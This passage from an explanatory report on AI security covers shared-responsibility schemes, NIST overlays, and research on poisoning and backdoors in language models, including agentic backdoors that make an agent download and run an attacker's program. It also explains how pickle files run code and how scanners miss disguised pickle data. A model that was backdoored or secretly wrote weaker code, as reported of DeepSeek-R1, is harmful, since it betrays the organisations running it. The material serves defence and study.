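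*Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), an earlier proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance, applies the three kinds of cloud service to generative AI. It assigns most of the work to a customer that rents only infrastructure. That customer chooses a ready-made model, checks its lineage (the earlier models and data it came from), vets any data used to train it further, and filters prompts. On a platform, the provider secures the model and its training data, the two sides share the filtering, and the customer secures the application. With finished software, the provider is responsible for the model, and the customer sees neither the model nor its training.

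Two of Manral's assignments are hard to reconcile with who controls what. Manral makes a customer that rents infrastructure responsible for securing the physical machines, although the provider supplies them. Manral also makes a customer that subscribes to finished software responsible for application security and much of the prompt filtering, although somebody else wrote the application. The terminology may explain the second assignment. Manral defines an "AI service user" as a company that builds applications with a provider's services, so the term could refer to the software vendor. But the scheme would then leave out the business that subscribes to the vendor's product.

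Newer schemes distinguish more parties. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* divides responsibility among cloud providers, model providers, application providers and "orchestrated service providers", which run the platforms that connect models to a company's systems. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) also gives separate roles to whoever supplies the data and whoever serves the model to users.

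These distinctions would help Fabrikam, whose assistant could involve a model developer, a cloud company and an accounting-software vendor. Fabrikam might have a contract only with the vendor. Banks have the same problem on a larger scale. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) treats it as an open question whether the cloud schemes can be adapted to banks' reliance on AI suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers.

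### When the customer answers for a part it cannot see or change

Shared-responsibility schemes assume that more control brings more responsibility. Banking is a hard case for this assumption. Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and the vendor keeps the code, data and method secret. The bank cannot inspect or change the model, so under this rule it should bear little responsibility.

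In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, three US agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold all of this information, but say that the principles of managing model risk still apply. They consider it sound practice for a bank to understand how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, and to have its own staff or outsiders validate the product. The bank should also keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and can adjust the output if necessary.

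The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agents. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) issued a separate framework in November that applies better to those systems. It calls them "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order introduced that term for what US agencies had called artificial intelligence. The framework, written for bank examiners, suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential harm from failure grows, however simple the technology. A rule-based program that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. *OCC Issues Supervisory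 Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the framework creates no enforceable standards, but that using AI doesn't change a bank's underlying legal obligations.

The rule about control therefore helps divide security tasks between a customer and a provider, but it doesn't determine who is accountable to the public. The bank in the example can't change the model, but it decides whether to use it, for which loans, how far to rely on its predictions, and when to stop using it. Holding the bank accountable for these decisions is easier to justify than holding it accountable for the model itself.

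The bank can compare the model's predictions with outcomes, which may reveal that the model is inaccurate but is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. An outside validator might find more if the vendor gave it access to the code and data, but few customers can count on that access. According to MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report*, because large language models are so expensive to train, most organisations will acquire one from somebody else, with little or no way to determine the risks of running it.

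A bank in this position can list the vendor's model in its threat model as a part it is responsible for but cannot fix. Of Shostack's four options, it can still eliminate the risk by not using the model, transfer some of it by contract, or accept it. It can also reduce the damage through controls outside the model, such as requiring a person to approve large loans.

Responsibilities after an attack are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters future work should clarify.

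### NIST's planned control overlays

NIST is planning AI overlays for SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that MITRE uses in SAFE-AI. A control is a safeguard, such as giving each user only the access they need. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST describes the overlays as a starting point and doesn't require organisations to use them.

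The series was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, until October 20, 2026, when it became Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, under the same executive order that changed the OCC's vocabulary. It will cover five use cases, according to NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Four are for organisations that use AI, with one each for generative models, predictive models, single agents and groups of agents. The fifth is for developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that the developer overlay would link the control catalogue to existing guidance on developing models securely and managing their misuse.

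The distinction between using and developing a model differs from the distinction between buying and building one. An organisation that downloads a predictive model and trains it further falls under "using and fine-tuning", although it controls the weights. NIST treats hosting separately. Abaya's summary of the project's 2025 concept paper describes scenarios for language models on an organisation's own premises and on a third party's systems, each combined with retrieval from the organisation's own data, the web, or both.

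In January, NIST (2026) published a more detailed annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. It reduces the concept paper's four use cases for this overlay to two, each covering both in-house and third-party hosting. In one, a model uses the organisation's own sensor data to predict when equipment will need maintenance. In the other, a model screens job applicants' CVs, so its input comes from the public. NIST can then explain, for each control, what changes when a third party hosts the model.

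The sample controls in the outline don't yet explain much of this. The system monitoring control, for example, describes tools that track interactions with all the datasets and algorithms used to train the model. An organisation that trains in-house can install such tools, but a subscriber would have to rely on the provider to install them.

In another sample control, on threat modelling, NIST assumes that the methods are consistent whether an organisation trains the model within the system's own security boundary, has a separate internal group train it, or buys it from a vendor. It is reasonable to ask the same questions in all three cases, since poisoning can affect the model in each. But the subscriber can't answer them from the same evidence, because it doesn't have the training data or the weights. NIST also assumes that an organisation has already adopted its moderate set of controls,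 which doesn't include threat modelling, so many organisations would have to add it.

Progress has been slower than planned. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target for the first two volumes to the quarter ending in June and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. When NIST updated the project page in October, the January outline was still the newest document listed.

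### What an outsider can reach

In NIST's recruitment example, applicants supply the model's input, and their CVs may later become training data because the organisation updates the model after interviewing and hiring people. Applicants can therefore reach two parts of the system even if the organisation trained and hosts the model itself, so a threat model has to cover outsiders' access as well as the organisation's own.

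Research on attacks usually specifies the attacker's visibility, such as knowledge of the weights, and control, such as the ability to alter the training data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examined how much access outsiders really had by comparing the assumptions behind six much-studied attacks with the way companies used AI. The six were poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model extraction (which the paper calls model stealing), membership inference and attribute inference, in which the attacker uses the weights to infer sensitive properties of the training data.

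The team recruited 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online AI communities. Participants filled in an anonymous 43-question questionnaire about one of their projects. About half had models in production, and three-quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America. The table shows their answers about third-party access. The rows don't add up to 100 percent, partly because some participants skipped questions.

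| What a third party might reach | No access | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Inputs, by sending queries | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Outputs | 37.0% | 49.1% |

The largest group of participants, 32.8 percent, let outsiders send queries and see the answers but gave them no access to the model or its training data. Another 25.1 percent gave outsiders no access to anything. Evasion attacks that need access to both the model and its inputs were therefore possible against only 4.1 percent of the projects, while those that work without access to the model were possible against 34.6 percent.

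Grosse and colleagues found all six attacks possible in practice, but concluded that researchers had often assumed attackers could do more than is realistic. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and in the other 3 the attacker altered more. Grosse and colleagues asked survey participants how much of their data came from public sources, as a rough measure of how much an outsider might be able to alter. About 30 percent of participants used no public data, and only around 11 percent fell in the 10 to 30 percent range used in most of the papers.

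That measure also overstates what an attacker can reach, since somebody who can edit one website can't edit every public source. But restricting access to the finished training set doesn't rule out tampering, because someone could have altered public data before the company collected it. Among participants who said outsiders had no access to their training data, 10 percent had taken more than three-quarters of it from public sources. Attacks in a few experiments had already succeeded with less than 3 percent of the data altered, and Grosse and colleagues called for more such experiments.

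Research and practice show a similar mismatch in the number of queries an attacker can make. About 36 percent of participants allowed none, 16 percent allowed fewer than 100, and another 16 percent set no limit. Only about 13 percent set a limit of 100 or more. Yet the attacks in 25 of 40 papers on model extraction needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, and those in 8 of 11 papers on evasion without access to the model needed between 100 and 1,000.

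This mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24 percent of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries (the sum of the survey's upper categories). Grosse and colleagues make the same point about attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. They also warn against basing a security assessment on the absence of a query limit, since a company can easily introduce one.

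An attacker may also reach a system through the model's supplier. Nearly half of the participants (48.1 percent) further trained a third party's model. An attacker who planted a backdoor in such a model would not need access to the company's own data.

These figures are dated and cover only one group of users. The questionnaire was not meant for people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about ordinary subscribers. The six attacks did not include prompt injection. Participants also reported only the access they knew about, so real exposure may have been greater. The finding most likely to still hold is that access differs widely between organisations, which is a reason to check it for each system instead of assuming an attacker has the abilities described in a research paper.

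### What practitioners know about these attacks

Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' knowledge of security, or of AI security in particular, and the access that outsiders had to their data or models. They suggest that business models and the type of application may affect access more. They ran 56 tests and set a strict threshold to avoid chance findings, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

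Participants who knew more about AI used less public data, and so did companies with more mature AI projects. This reduces one opportunity for poisoning, although the survey doesn't show that security was the reason.

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students. Professionals with education or work experience in cybersecurity tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but those with a background in machine learning showed no such tendency.

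The evidence for this is weak. The team ran six tests on 12 people, and the results for cybersecurity had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. Correcting for six tests, as Grosse and colleagues did for theirs, would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and neither result would be significant. The data may also be older than the publication date suggests, because the team recruited some of the professionals at a conference in 2023.

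Kakkad and colleagues describe earlier interview studies with larger samples and similar findings. One covered 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems. Another, with 72 participants, found that practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because they prioritised making the system work. A third found that people at small companies often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems.

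The attacks the professionals thought most likely also don't match the access that Grosse and colleagues recorded. Kakkad and colleagues asked the eight of the 12 who had worked with neural networks which attack on such a network was most likely to apply. Five chose poisoning through a large amount of malicious data, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse engineering of the model. In the 2023 survey, however, outsiders could send inputs to a model far more often than they could reach its training data. Eight people are too few to show a general misjudgement, and some may have worked on systems that learn from their users, where poisoning is easier.

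The 12 professionals considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical STRIDE categories for machine learning. They were least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team that followed those priorities for an agent might pay too little attention to the agent's permissions.

The students' part of the study tested teaching through two exercises in the style of a hacking competition. All 15 students were security enthusiasts at Carnegie Mellon University. In the harder exercise, they fed malicious messages to a bakery's chatbot until it put a cookie in the wrong product category. Nine had already learned about attacks on websites through such competitions, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. After the exercises, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated.

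The professionals and the students did different things, so the study can't show whether industry or academia understands these attacks better. It also didn't cover what outsiders could reach, so it can't be used to update the 2023 access figures.

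## Securing a model trained in-house

An organisation that trains its own model has to protect every part of it. If Fabrikam trains its own fraud model, it has to guard the training data, the training machines and the weights, as well as the server, the database and the laptops.

### From the data source to the deployed model

Protection starts with the incoming data. Fabrikam would train on several years of sales files, and anyone who can write to the folder that holds them can add false ones. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends computing a cryptographic hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It also recommends that people sign each revision they make, and that the organisation keep an append-only ledger of revisions so that nobody can secretly rewrite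 it.

Labels need their own protection, as the renewable-energy company's unsigned labels showed, but an attacker can sometimes poison a model without access to them. NIST (2025) describes malware detectors that learn from files submitted by outsiders and labelled by antivirus software. An attacker can choose which files to submit but can't control their labels, and researchers have still found ways to poison models under that restriction.

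Data scientists then turn the raw records into features, the values a model takes as input, such as each salesperson's average over the past three months. Many companies keep features in a feature store, a database that can supply both the training program and the live model. An attacker who alters a value there may change today's predictions and what the next version learns. Notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, are easy to overlook, but they may contain customer records in their saved output or a database password in their code.

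The training job usually runs under its own account, which has to read the data and save the weights. If that account can also edit the data or publish a model, anyone who steals its credentials can do the same. In its January outline for predictive AI, NIST therefore applies the principle of least privilege to services and automated pipelines as well as to people. NSA also recommends verifying the database at the start of each run. If verification fails, the team should stop training and audit the whole database.

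The training program periodically saves checkpoints, or copies of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run. A late checkpoint is worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. Finished versions go into a model registry, which records each version and which one is in use. Someone who can write to the registry can replace the model without touching the data or the training code, and a model file can also contain malicious code. Kressel and colleagues consider restricting write access the most important protection against a model being lost or corrupted.

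Each retraining repeats the pipeline from the beginning. If Fabrikam retrains every month on recent sales, every salesperson contributes training data. NIST gives the example of systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators retrain these systems because a plant's normal readings change over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

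The NSA advises organisations to protect user feedback as carefully as the original training data and to validate the model again whenever new data enters it. It also suggests that gradual changes in performance probably come from data drift (ordinary changes in the input), while abrupt ones probably come from an attacker. This rule works for crude attacks, but a patient attacker could make the change gradual, and a backdoor may not affect any of the figures the team monitors.

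### Lower accuracy and hidden triggers

Some poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything. In early examples, attackers sent spam containing many words from legitimate e-mails, which taught spam filters to block legitimate e-mails too. Attackers can also simply give training examples false labels, but according to NIST they may have to control a large percentage of the data. The damage also usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy.

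For language models, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this damage with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. If *P* is the perplexity on clean test data, the damage is

Δ = *P*(poisoned model) / *P*(clean model) − 1.

For example, a rise from 20 to 22 gives Δ = 0.1, or 10 percent. In the study, the effect of a given share of poisoned training data on Δ depends on both the size of the model and how far training has progressed.

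A backdoor leaves general performance almost unchanged, and the share of poisoned data may matter less than it does for attacks that degrade the whole model. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to contradict what the model learns from the poisoned ones. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack because they train on more text.

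### The 250-document study

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

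The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in total. It compared each model's output on 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

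In the experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, though 100 were not. With 250, the trigger phrase raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference to the attack's success.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1,680 each on average. The table compares them with four training sets and shows how many documents an attacker would need for each if the requirement were a fixed 0.1 percent of the data. The first row is a hypothetical collection of 10,000 Fabrikam documents of the same average length. The last row uses a 2022 estimate by researchers at the AI company DeepMind for a model with 520 billion weights, far larger than any in the study.

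| Training set | Tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents in 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrikam's own documents | 16.8 million | 2.5% | 10 |
| Model with 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| Model with 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| Model with 520 billion weights | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | About 6.5 million |

A fixed number is worse than a fixed percentage for the developer of a large model, who might have expected an attacker to need hundreds of thousands of documents. It is better for Fabrikam, because 250 poisoned documents would make up 2.5 percent of its 10,000. If someone reads 120 of those documents at random, the sample has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.975<sup>120</sup>) of including at least one poisoned document. For the same chance with the 13-billion-weight model, someone would have to read about 1.9 million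 documents. The reader would still have to recognise the poisoned document, which is easy with gibberish and much harder with plausible text.

Fabrikam is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on 10,000 documents than to train one from scratch. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, using a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning through the web.

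250 shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. The pretraining experiments also left out the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment with a different trigger, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

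An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a greater obstacle than the number of documents needed. For a corpus built from the public web, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to tamper with 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 into the final dataset. An employee who can write to Fabrikam's document store needs to add only 250 documents.

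### What later studies found

Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and included the later stages of training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make an agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program.

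The backdoor survived with 0.1 percent of the text poisoned. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test prompts, and its rate for a single attempt was 50.9 percent. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, those rates were only 10.5 percent and 1.8 percent. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

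However, Hu and colleagues trained five models with 250 documents each and found no effect in any of them. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command for 1.4 percent of prompts over 32 attempts. Each result comes from a single run, which is weak evidence because three runs of the same experiment at 0.1 percent ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent. The documents were also only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much text as in the 2025 study. Even so, the results suggest that it takes more poison to train a model to perform a harmful action that survives further training than to train it to produce gibberish.

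Clean training at the end does not reliably disable a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the examples that teach a model to refuse requests was enough to make a trigger work more than 90 percent of the time. Clean preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, then stopped the trigger from working. But the same type of training barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted during pretraining, whose success rate fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 percent.

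Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). In their simplest experiment, they trained an image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled only 9.8 percent of them as 7. That figure rose to 60.5 percent after they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data.

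This is probably because, in the poisoned pictures alone, the false label could go with either the patch or the shape of the digit. The clean pictures rule out the shape, which leaves the patch. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 8 billion weights. On their own, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect, but with 100,000 clean examples added, the trigger worked on 72 percent of prompts.

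These findings conflict with one of the NSA's recommendations, which is to add clean data until it outnumbers a small amount of poisoned data. Doing so may still protect general accuracy, but it may do nothing against a trigger or make matters worse, at least in models of the sizes tested so far. A team that approves each dataset separately can also miss a backdoor that appears only when the datasets are combined, so it should test the model trained on the final mixture.

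### Defences against poisoning

Source control for data keeps every version and records who made each change and why, which makes tampering easier to trace. It also takes more storage and slows down small corrections. A signature proves who approved a change, but a dishonest employee can still sign a false label.

Separation of duties addresses that problem by requiring two people for a sensitive change. At Fabrikam, the person who labels sales would not approve the labels, and the person who runs the training could not publish the model. Kressel and colleagues warn that access controls reduce the risk from insiders without removing it, because insiders have legitimate access. Separating duties takes staff time, and a company with one data scientist may have to ask someone outside the team to approve changes.

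A team can also search the data for poison before training. One method leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added, but this takes a great deal of computing and won't catch a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged. Other methods remove outliers, which is risky for a fraud model because real fraud is rare and unusual, and the filter may discard the examples most useful for training. A team can instead train several models on different parts of the data and take a vote of their predictions, so that poison in one part affects only some of the votes. This multiplies the computing needed to train and run the model.

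Held-out tests use examples left out of training. Fabrikam could set aside sales that auditors have checked and store them where the people who prepare the training data can't change them. The company gives up some training data and pays for the audits, but it should notice a general loss of accuracy before the model goes into use.

Finding a trigger is harder, but Fabrikam's model has a limited set of inputs. If the company sells 2,000 products, a tester can put each product code into 100 known frauds and see whether any code makes the model approve them. That takes 200,000 predictions, which need little compute for a small model. Testing every pair of codes would take about 200 million predictions. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list all the possible triggers.

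Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to control what an agent does than to guarantee clean data. An organisation can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require a person to confirm risky commands. These measures work whatever the trigger is, but they make the agent slower and less useful.

### Leakage of the organisation's own data

An organisation that trains a model in-house can leak its records through the model's weights, because the model may memorise parts of its training data. A subscriber that never trains on its own records avoids this risk. Fabrikam may allow each manager to open only one region's files, but a language model trained on all the files has no such restriction built into its weights, so a manager could ask it about another region's customers.

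Kressel and colleagues propose that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the organisation should assume that the information is now part of the model and protect the model accordingly. Under this rule, a developer can't copy a model trained on real customer records to a less secure test server. The rule is cautious, since the model may have memorised very little, but proving that it has memorised nothing is difficult.

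The simplest defence is to leave out data the model doesn't need, or to replace names and account numbers with realistic substitutes, though some of the removed details might have helped the model. Another option is to keep confidential documents out of training and supply them through retrieval, after checking that the user is allowed to read each one. This keeps their contents out of the weights, but it gives an attacker another place to plant a prompt injection.

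Differential privacy is a stronger defence, with a mathematical guarantee. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

In other words, one record can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who studies the model learns very little about whether a particular record was in the data. With ε = 3, it is about 20, a much weaker guarantee. Methods for neural networks usually limit how much each example can change the weights and add random noise to each update. They also relax the guarantee by adding a small constant to the right-hand side.

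The noise reduces accuracy, as the NSA points out, and training needs more computing. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare cases, which is a serious drawback when the rare cases are the frauds. The guarantee applies to a single record, so a customer with 500 sales in the data has much less protection unless Fabrikam treats all those sales as one record, which requires more noise.

### Theft of weights

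A thief can take the weights from the registry, a checkpoint, a backup or the server that runs the model. Fabrikam can encrypt the stored files, restrict who may read them, delete checkpoints it no longer needs, and monitor data leaving its network. Monitoring works better for large models because a large transfer may stand out. A model with 13 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 26 gigabytes, while a fraud model with a million weights would fit in an e-mail attachment.

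Encrypting the files doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the computer has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by processing the weights in a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked work on AI security by importance, with confidential computing fourth and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. The module still has to be developed. For a small fraud model, either measure would probably cost more than the theft it prevents.

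An attacker can also copy a model by querying it. Fabrikam can require users to log in, limit the number of queries and look for unusual patterns, but strict limits get in the way of legitimate users with a lot of work. It can also give an attacker less information by returning only "flagged" or "not flagged" instead of the model's confidence score, but auditors use that score to decide which sales to check first. Even without an account, salespeople can learn something about the model by noticing which of their sales lead to questions.

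### Rollback and retraining

If someone tampers with the model, the fastest response is to roll back to an earlier version. This can take minutes if the registry still has one, but the company loses whatever the model has learned since. Rollback helps only if the earlier version predates the tampering, and a backdoor may go unnoticed through several versions. The history of data changes and a signed record of each training run can together show which versions were trained on the altered examples.

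The company then has to remove those examples and retrain. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars. Fabrikam could retrain its fraud model in hours, and would probably spend more on checking the labels again. A company can't cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. The thief keeps a working copy of the model and can use it to practise evading the next version.

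Recovery also depends on keeping old data, which conflicts with the defences against leakage. Any earlier version of the training set may contain customer records that Fabrikam would otherwise delete. NSA recommends an append-only database where feasible but accepts that organisations may have to delete older material. Fabrikam therefore has to decide how many months of versions to keep, and it cannot exactly rebuild a model once it has deleted the version used to train it.

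## Securing a downloaded model

Fabrikam may want a language model to read the notes that salespeople attach to their files. Training one from scratch would cost too much, but the company can download one from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, and run it on its own server. This differs from both building a model and buying one as a service, because Fabrikam controls the hosting but didn't see the training. It may also have no contract with the developer and nobody to call when something goes wrong.

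*Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) describes a fully open-source model as one whose developer releases the code, the training data and the weights. Many downloadable models are only open-weight, and with those Fabrikam gets the weights without the training data.

Such a download can do harm in three ways. The file may run code on Fabrikam's server when a program loads it, the weights may contain a hidden trigger, and the model or the software that runs it may be a counterfeit.

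### Files that run code

Many developers save their models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them in order when it loads the file. Most of the instructions do routine things, such as creating a list or adding an item to it. Others import a function by name and call it, which some models need to rebuild their more complicated parts. An attacker can use the same instructions to import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command of their choice. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model, and has the same access as the program loading it.

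Formats such as safetensors and GGUF prevent a model file from running code when it is loaded, because they hold only data in a fixed layout and the loading program copies the numbers into memory. A company that has only a pickle file can convert it, but should do so on an isolated machine because conversion means loading the pickle file once.

In *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues measured how common pickle still is. They examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3 percent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. File extensions were a poor guide to whether a file needed pickle. Of 1,266 suspected pickle files for which the hub's scanner gave no result, 580 did not need it. *PickleBall* (2025) sorted models by extension, so it may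 have counted too many as pickle.

A file in an unsafe format may still be harmless. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 5,840 of the pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 by hand, along with 685 that had no scan result, and found nothing malicious. This doesn't establish how common malicious files are, because the sample wasn't random and the study left out unpopular repositories, where a newly uploaded malicious file would normally start. Even in a random sample of 706 files, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent, or roughly 40 of the 9,544. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about 100 malicious models on the hub that ran an attacker's code when loaded, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) recount in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*.

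### What scanners miss

A scanner checks a file for risky functions before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on the 706 harmless files and on nine demonstration attacks. Seven of the attacks packaged the pickle data in a way that machine-learning software could read but scanners couldn't. The other two changed Python's table of short codes for functions, so that a harmless-looking code stood for the function that runs commands.

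| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms on harmless files | Seven packaging attacks | Two code-table attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | Could not scan | Missed both |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% | Could not scan | Flagged both |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | Could not scan | Could not scan |

False alarms matter because staff who see a warning on every fourth file will learn to ignore warnings. All three scanners flagged all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. Most of these were object-detection models that use a general-purpose Python function which attackers also use, so the function's name alone doesn't show whether a file is malicious.

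A restricted loader runs only functions on an approved list. This stops attacks that need other functions, but the loader also rejects some legitimate models. The one introduced in *PickleBall* rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, imitates the loading process without carrying out the risky instructions. It then uses a language model to check whether the suspicious steps look like an attack. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the malicious files used methods that researchers already knew. The steps passed to the language model also include text from the suspect file, which an attacker could use for prompt injection.

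For most companies, it is simpler to refuse pickle files, since about nine in ten of the popular repositories contain none. Code can still arrive in other ways. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also lists compiled libraries bundled with a model and malicious custom operations in ONNX files. The paper's demonstration nevertheless accepted ONNX as a safe format, so a list of approved formats should also state the conditions for accepting them.

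### Hidden triggers in somebody else's weights

A weights file that contains only numbers can still carry a backdoor. A malicious publisher who controls the training data can poison as much of it as necessary, test the trigger, and release the version in which it works best. An outside attacker would first have to get poisoned documents into someone else's training data.

The downloading organisation also has fewer ways to find the trigger. It can't search the training data, and a poisoned model may perform normally on ordinary tests of ability, as Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did. Fabrikam could train the model further on its own clean data, but the same experiments showed that a backdoor planted early can survive later training almost intact.

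Nathanson and colleagues ran automated probes on a compressed copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Like a membership-inference attack, the probes measured how easily the model could predict particular passages. They treat the results as reasons to look more closely, not as certification, which is sensible because a probe can only test the passages and triggers that somebody thought of. They also list the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, among the places where an attacker could hide a trigger, so an organisation should check that file as carefully as the weights.

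Trigger-like behaviour doesn't have to be deliberate. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. This doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour, but a company using the model to write software would face the same risk either way, and a standard coding test would be unlikely to reveal it.

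As with a model trained in-house, the most dependable defence is to limit what the model can do. If Fabrikam's model can flag a sale for review but can't approve one, the worst a trigger can do is keep a fraudulent sale from being flagged. Auditors can catch some of these fraudulent sales by checking a random sample of unflagged sales.

### Counterfeit models and compromised software

If people will download an imitation of a well-known model, an attacker may not need to compromise the original. Nathanson and colleagues list lookalike models, lookalike providers, and names that obscure a model's family or version as threats. A Fabrikam engineer who searches the hub for a popular model may find dozens of copies that other users have converted or compressed. Any given copy could be legitimate, but the original developer's reputation is not evidence that it is.

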